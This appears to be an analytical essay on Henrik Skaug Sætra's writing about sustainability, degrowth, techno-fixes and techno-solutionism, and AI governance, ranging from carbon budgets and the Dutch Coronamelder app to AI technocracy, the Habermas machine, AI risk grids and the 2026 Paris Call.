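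How fast emissions must fall depends on the temperature limit. At this year's rate of emissions, the world would use up its remaining carbon budget for 2°C of warming in 24 years, for 1.7°C in 12 years and for 1.5°C in less than four, according to CSIRO. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, each budget would last twice as long. Starting now, they would have to fall each year by about 2% of today's level to stay within 2°C, about 4% for 1.7°C and about 14% for 1.5°C. Total emissions have instead grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

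Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, hold rich countries to a stricter standard, a share of the remaining carbon budget in proportion to each country's population. Of 36 high-income countries, 11 achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, and their emissions fell by an average of 1.6% a year. At their 2013–2019 rates, they would need 223 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. To stay within their shares for 1.5°C, they would have had to be cutting emissions by 30% a year by 2025.

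Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries need to reduce demand and stop pursuing growth. But their figures suggest that ending growth alone would achieve only a small part of the emissions cuts they call for. In Britain, which came closest to its target, emissions per unit of GDP fell by 5.3% a year, but total emissions fell by only 3.1% because the economy was growing. With no growth and the same technical progress, total emissions would have fallen by about 5.3%, while the target for 2025 was 16%. Ending growth would therefore have closed roughly a sixth of the gap. Larger cuts in consumption would close more of it but make the problems that Randers lists harder to solve.

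This calculation assumes that technical progress would continue at the same speed without growth. Simon Mair, in *Can we really have green growth?*, makes the same assumption when he argues that growth has offset most of the efficiency gains since 1990. Borgebund would probably reject this assumption, since he thinks the pursuit of profit drives both growth and innovation. If he is right, ending growth would also slow the spread of clean technology. But if innovation depends more on public research and regulation, a country could give up growth with less harm to the climate. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what drives innovation, which Chapter 18 does not address.

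Carbon dioxide is also only part of the environmental damage that the SDGs cover. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) argues on physical grounds that green growth moves harm around, for example from exhaust pipes to the mines that supply metal for car batteries. The argument is a fair warning, but it does not show that the new harm is as large as the old. *Global methane footprints growth and drivers 1990-2023* (2025) finds that only 30 of 164 countries reduced methane emissions from both their production and their consumption between 2013 and 2023. Developed countries were the only group to do so while their economies grew.

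Markets may also cut the emissions that are cheapest to remove and then slow down. The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electricity could remove around 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power and road transport. The rest comes from sources such as aviation, shipping, industrial heat and farming, where cleaner methods are often more expensive. Companies have little reason to adopt these methods unless governments subsidise them or tax or ban the polluting ones. This is a good argument for political control whether or not the economy should grow.

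### Small changes and radical ones

In Chapter 19, Sætra retreats from the more radical implications of Chapter 18. He accepts that ending growth and changing every institution at once would probably fail the worst off. He also thinks one can defend the Brundtland commission's pragmatism as necessary. He writes that the choice may be between "likely incremental change and unlikely radical change", and he does not try to settle it. He expects technology to be essential in any future, including one without growth.

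These concessions are reasonable, but they leave Sætra's criticism of growth without a programme. He does not say when rich countries should stop growing or how they would pay for pensions afterwards. If growth has to continue for some time, someone must limit its damage, and much of that will depend on technology. Sætra is then relying on the same hope of decoupling that he criticises in the SDGs.

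The book offers more on political control of technology than on economic growth. Brevini's carbon labels and Ibrahim's agreements for sharing river data are specific proposals that governments could adopt whether their economies are growing or shrinking. The changes are small, but the evidence on emissions suggests that such changes can add up when many countries make them.

Political control can also work against sustainability. Borgebund warns that politicians who want to win the next election tend to postpone painful decisions, and that interest groups defend polluting jobs. This year, for example, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did not directly reduce emissions from road transport in India and Japan because both countries fix the price of fuel for road vehicles, as CSIRO notes. Protecting drivers from a sudden price rise is understandable, and voters may well have wanted it. Counter-experts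 could have explained to them how the policy would affect the climate, but many would probably still have preferred cheap petrol.

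## The later definition of techno-solutionism and its use in AI governance

In December 2024, twenty months after the book came out, Sætra returned to its central term in an article with Selinger. They argue that critics have turned both "techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" into insults. Weinberg had used "techno-fix" as praise and Morozov had used "techno-solutionism" as abuse, but many writers now use either word for any naive or dishonest proposal that involves technology. A critic who calls a project a techno-fix in this sense has already judged it a failure and need not explain why.

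Sætra and Selinger see three mistakes in making failure part of the definition of techno-solutionism. Past failures can make another failure likely but not certain. People with different values may also judge the same results differently, so one community can reasonably accept a remedy that another rejects. Finally, critics who dismiss techno-fixes tend to forget Weinberg's reason for wanting them, which was that people's behaviour is hard to change quickly.

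### Two neutral definitions

Sætra and Selinger set four criteria for a good definition. It should fit everyday speech, be clear, apply easily to examples, and leave open whether the thing it names is good or bad. They include the last criterion because they want scholars, activists and journalists who disagree about politics to use the same words, and few people adopt a term biased against their views.

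In everyday speech, "fixing" applies to things that have broken, such as a shelf or a bicycle wheel, and a fix restores roughly what was there before. Talk of fixing poverty sounds odd because there was no earlier state without poverty to restore. A solution, however, can create something new and may take a long time.

They define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that requires no new social norms and only minimal political power or economic incentives to change how individuals behave. Solutionism is a way of thinking about social problems, marked by confidence that people can find many ways to overcome them, typically by greatly changing social norms. Techno-solutionism, in the 2024 definition, is solutionism that relies on technology and on "Promethean optimism" about science and engineering.

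Carbon capture is a techno-fix because it could reduce emissions while the economy and the energy system stay much the same. Using diabetes drugs to treat obesity is another, because it spares people from changing their diet and society from changing how it produces food. Examples of techno-solutionism include the more radical kinds of geoengineering, which would manage the climate, and running an economy with computer systems instead of human institutions. Chile tried something like this in the early 1970s with Project Cybersyn. Techno-solutionism is therefore a form of social engineering, which Weinberg had hoped technology would make less necessary.

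The new definitions are fairer than the old usage, but not completely neutral. "Promethean" suggests hubris to many readers. Sætra and Selinger also compare a possible harm of techno-fixes with the good intentions of techno-solutionism. They write that techno-fixes may weaken a society's resilience by ignoring root causes, while techno-solutionism aims to strengthen it.

### Electric cars and other hard cases

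Sætra and Selinger also list electric cars as a techno-fix, since they can reduce pollution while people keep driving. Norway, where Sætra works, is a good test case. Its government exempted electric cars from purchase tax in 1990 and from the 25% value-added tax in 2001, and added benefits such as cheaper tolls and access to bus lanes. On a car that cost 400,000 kroner before tax, the value-added tax exemption alone saved the buyer 100,000 kroner. In 2024, almost nine in ten new cars sold in Norway were electric.

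These incentives were far from minimal, so Norway's electric cars do not meet the definition of a techno-fix. They are not techno-solutionism either, because Norwegians still own cars and use them in much the same way. Neither definition covers technologies that change little about how people live but need strong state incentives. Sætra and Selinger could reply that the tax breaks changed only which car people bought. That is true, but then the definition of a techno-fix should drop the part about incentives and rely only on the part about norms.

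Geoengineering is hard to classify for a different reason. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet without anyone having to drive less or eat differently, so at the level of individuals it looks like an extreme techno-fix. At the level of whole societies it would be a radical change, because governments would have to agree on a target temperature and maintain the spraying for decades. Sætra's 2023 framework distinguishes between these two levels, but the 2024 definitions do not.

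The definitions also concern what a technology requires, which may be very different from what it causes. The snowmobile required no new norms from the Skolt herders when they first bought it, but it still transformed their community. If Sætra was right in 2023 that purely substitutional change is rare, many techno-fixes will change norms that their promoters meant to leave alone. An assessment that classifies a technology as a techno-fix in the new sense therefore still has to examine its effects.

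One of the 2023 book's main criticisms is of the SDGs' aim of decoupling, which relies on technology to remove the side effects of the existing economy. By the 2024 definitions, this is closer to a techno-fix than to techno-solutionism. Degrowth, which would change norms about work and consumption, is closer to solutionism, though not the technological kind. The new definitions don't weaken the book's arguments against the SDGs' approach to growth, but its subtitle no longer describes them well.

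### The Dutch contact-tracing app

Siffels and Sharon (2024) defended a critical meaning of "technosolutionism" (their spelling) in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, published five weeks before Sætra and Selinger's article. Following Morozov, they hold that technosolutionists start from a technology and then construct a problem to suit it, which is more than applying a technological fix to the wrong problem. For example, once sensors can record a person's sleep, sleep becomes something to optimise.

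Their case is Coronamelder, a smartphone app that the Dutch government announced on 7 April 2020. The government kept its plan for an app throughout, but its reasons for the app and its expectations of it changed. At first, the app was supposed to reduce the workload of the regional health services, which did not have enough staff to trace the contacts of everyone with Covid-19. By late April, officials had added other reasons: manual tracing was too slow, missed some contacts and revealed too little about how the virus spread. When the government released the app that autumn, speed and completeness were the only reasons left, and the app did nothing to support the health services' work. Officials had first hoped that 60% of people would use it. Later they said they would have to start using it and then see how effective it was.

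Siffels and Sharon accept that people always construct problems to some extent, by deciding what to count as a problem and how to describe it. They object that the government did this badly, without carefully discussing alternatives. They identify three resulting harms. The process undermined democratic decision-making, and it gave Google and Apple, whose software the app relied on, a role in public health policy. It also left behind an "orphan problem", the shortage of contact tracers. Public debate about the app's ethics did not prevent these harms, because it dealt with design questions such as privacy rather than whether the government should build an app at all.

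The documents Siffels and Sharon cite clearly show that Coronamelder's purpose changed, but a new purpose is not always a sign of bad reasoning. Officials may learn that a tool is better suited to another task, and faster warnings were a sensible aim in a pandemic. The Dutch government can be faulted, however, for not seriously comparing the app with other ways of achieving the new aim. Siffels and Sharon also chose Coronamelder as a "prime example", so it cannot show how common this pattern is.

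By the 2024 definition, Coronamelder was probably a techno-fix, since people only had to install an app and respond to its warnings. That label is accurate but doesn't explain what went wrong. Sætra and Selinger could still describe the fault separately, and they have a good reason to keep it out of the definition, because critics often guess at the motives of people who promote technology. Siffels and Sharon largely avoid such guessing by comparing what officials wrote in April with what they wrote in October. Their concept is better for examining how a government reached a decision, while the neutral definitions are better for sorting proposals beforehand. The critical meaning may survive anyway, since Sætra himself, in a later interview on Pondering AI, described techno-fixes and techno-solutionism as attempts to "optimize away" the social and political side of problems.

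### Making companies disclose AI's effects

Many large companies publish environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, which investors use to compare companies. As part of his work on AI governance, Sætra (2021) looked for a way to include AI in these reports in *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI*. He then proposed an "AI ESG protocol" in 2022.

Sætra explained in Pondering AI's *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra* that a company can score well on the usual ESG measures without saying anything about the harm its AI might do. When he examined reports from Google and Microsoft, he found little about AI in the numbers and mostly praise for the companies' good deeds in the text. A company report is an example of isolationist analysis if, for instance, it announces that the company's tutoring software serves the education goal (SDG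 4) but does not mention which children cannot use it.

The protocol has three tiers. In the first, every company would report basic facts such as its greenhouse gas emissions and the diversity of its board. In the second and third, it would give more detail about its sector and its particular activities. Some questions require a short written answer, for example about who in the company is responsible for an AI system, because Sætra thinks numbers alone leave out too much. He designed the protocol to work with existing reporting standards so that companies would not need a separate system.

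Sætra does not expect companies to be good. He agrees with Adam Smith that bakers make bread to earn money, and he wants regulation that makes decent behaviour profitable. Disclosure helps only if investors, customers or regulators act on the information. A shareholder may read that a system works badly for a minority of users and still keep the shares because the system is profitable. The protocol would make rules easier to write and enforce, but it cannot replace them.

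### From a defence of technocracy to doubts about it

In 2020, Sætra had been much more open to letting AI govern. Technocracy is rule by scientific and technical experts, and in the version he considered, people choose society's goals while the experts decide how to reach them. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asked whether AI could take the experts' place. He made the case in three steps:

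1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and the first purpose of politics is to find these values.
2. Governments should carry out the policies that are best by this standard.
3. In some complex areas, AI is better than humans at finding and carrying out such policies.

If all three are true, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra did not believe that AI was good enough in 2020. He assumed the third step in order to test whether political objections would still defeat the argument, and imagined a "magical decision box" that makes better policies than human experts although nobody understands how it works. He then answered five objections:

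| Objection | Sætra's reply in 2020 |
|---|---|
| People need to take part in politics | They would still debate basic values, and more of them might join in |
| Government without participation is not legitimate | Citizens could set the goals and help design the algorithms |
| Machines are not moral | AI already influences bail and loans, so the real issue is which humans are responsible |
| Nobody can follow the reasoning | Politicians cannot follow all their experts' reasoning either, but they can judge results |
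| Nobody is accountable | A human council or the system's producers could be |

His evidence for the second reply was WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought it fairer. Sætra concluded that the objections do not defeat AI technocracy as long as humans control its goals, supervise it and have a backup if it fails.

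Sætra also objected to an earlier article by Jathan Sadowski and Selinger because it seemed to treat technocracy as bad by definition. He wanted people to show why democracy is good instead of assuming it. The 2024 article, which he wrote with Selinger, likewise argues against treating techno-solutionism as bad by definition.

The weak point of the 2020 argument is its division between goals and means. If citizens tell an AI system to protect both health and jobs in a pandemic, the system still has to decide how many jobs a week of lower infections is worth, which is a question of values. If citizens must answer every such question, they are making policy again. Sætra acknowledged, citing Næss, that technical questions are also political, but the defence depends on separating most technical questions from political ones.

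By July 2024, Sætra's emphasis had changed. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, an article for the political science blog The Loop, he still thought that AI could help people encounter other views and analyse difficult subjects such as climate policy. But he argued that deliberation is more than a way to find the best outcome, because citizens who meet become curious about one another and try to understand what others want. He concluded that AI should make deliberation easier rather than replace it.

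He developed this view in the later interview on Pondering AI, after writing a book called *How to Save Democracy from AI*. His main example was Google DeepMind's "Habermas machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of deliberative democracy. The system collects the opinions of a small group and writes a statement that the members can accept. In DeepMind's study, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Sætra accepts this result, but points out that the group can reach agreement without its members ever speaking to each other. He worries that the next step would be a "digital twin" that represents each citizen, and that its designers could influence politics through how they translate opinions into data.

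Sætra's later position differs from the 2020 argument mainly on goals. In the interview, he says that a society continually works out its values and goals through the messy process of democracy. If so, nobody can find the values first and then hand the rest to a machine, and the first step of the shallow defence fails. Both positions still require people to take part and give AI a role. In a lecture summary published by the University of Oslo, he treats the 2020 argument as a challenge to people who value human involvement in politics, who may need new and stronger arguments for it.

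Some of Sætra's newer claims need more evidence. In the interview, he says that people who let AI read, summarise and write for them lose practice in skills that citizens need. This is plausible, but he cites no measurements there. He also warns about echo chambers in the interview, although he had written in The Loop that the evidence does not support fears that they increase polarisation.

The 2024 definitions are useful here if one applies them to a particular use of a tool rather than to the tool itself. If a town council holds its usual public meeting and then uses a Habermas machine to draft a compromise, it has adopted something like a techno-fix. If it instead cancels its meetings and uses the machine to determine what residents want, it has changed what democracy means in that town. Residents might reasonably welcome the first use and still reject the second.

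### Short-term and long-term risks

People who want political control of AI also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that it distracted from existing harms, such as discrimination, and some suspected the companies behind it of trying to avoid regulation. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and the philosopher Danaher, who defended a modest techno-optimism, proposed that both sides use the ordinary risk management that many companies already practise.

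Risk managers place each risk on a grid by its likelihood and impact. In Sætra and Danaher's tentative version, an AI system that escapes control and causes human extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while biased decisions are extremely likely but have a lower overall impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which it can no longer emit so much carbon, and its managers would not think they had to choose between the two.

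The comparison is sensible, but the grid cannot settle the dispute because the answer depends so much on the probabilities. If an event that would kill all 8 billion people had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the expected deaths would be 80 million. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, they would be 80,000. Both probabilities could go in the box for low likelihood, but they would justify very different amounts of spending and regulation. Sætra and Danaher admit that their placements are hypothetical and that experts would need to do extensive analysis.

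Sætra and Danaher also recognise that some critics reject any shared grid, because they think that even discussing extinction gives influence to the people who raise it. They reply that the two groups could still cooperate on particular rules, such as audits of algorithms or bans on some military uses. They mention alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, only as a concern of one group, and take no position on how to solve it.

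### Political control in late 2026

Sætra calls on governments to understand AI well enough to regulate it, to force companies to disclose its effects, and to involve citizens in deciding what it is for. He praised the EU's AI Act and its laws on digital services and markets as steps in the right direction. In the later Pondering AI interview, he regretted that European leaders had begun to retreat from such protections for the sake of growth.

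International agreements are much weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts would provide some of the information Sætra wants companies to disclose. But the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signatories can still disagree about when a danger is serious enough to stop a project. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

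Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). This is closer to what Sætra asks for, because it has a deadline and would not leave companies to supervise themselves. But it is only a request, and governments that stayed out of the Paris Call may have little interest in stricter terms.

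Even a binding treaty would meet only part of Sætra's demand. He told Pondering AI in 2023 that the EU's AI laws, which he supports, had come about in a rather technocratic way, without much involvement from grassroots movements. Diplomats and companies could negotiate a global framework in the same way, which would protect citizens better from AI without giving them much more say in what it is used for.
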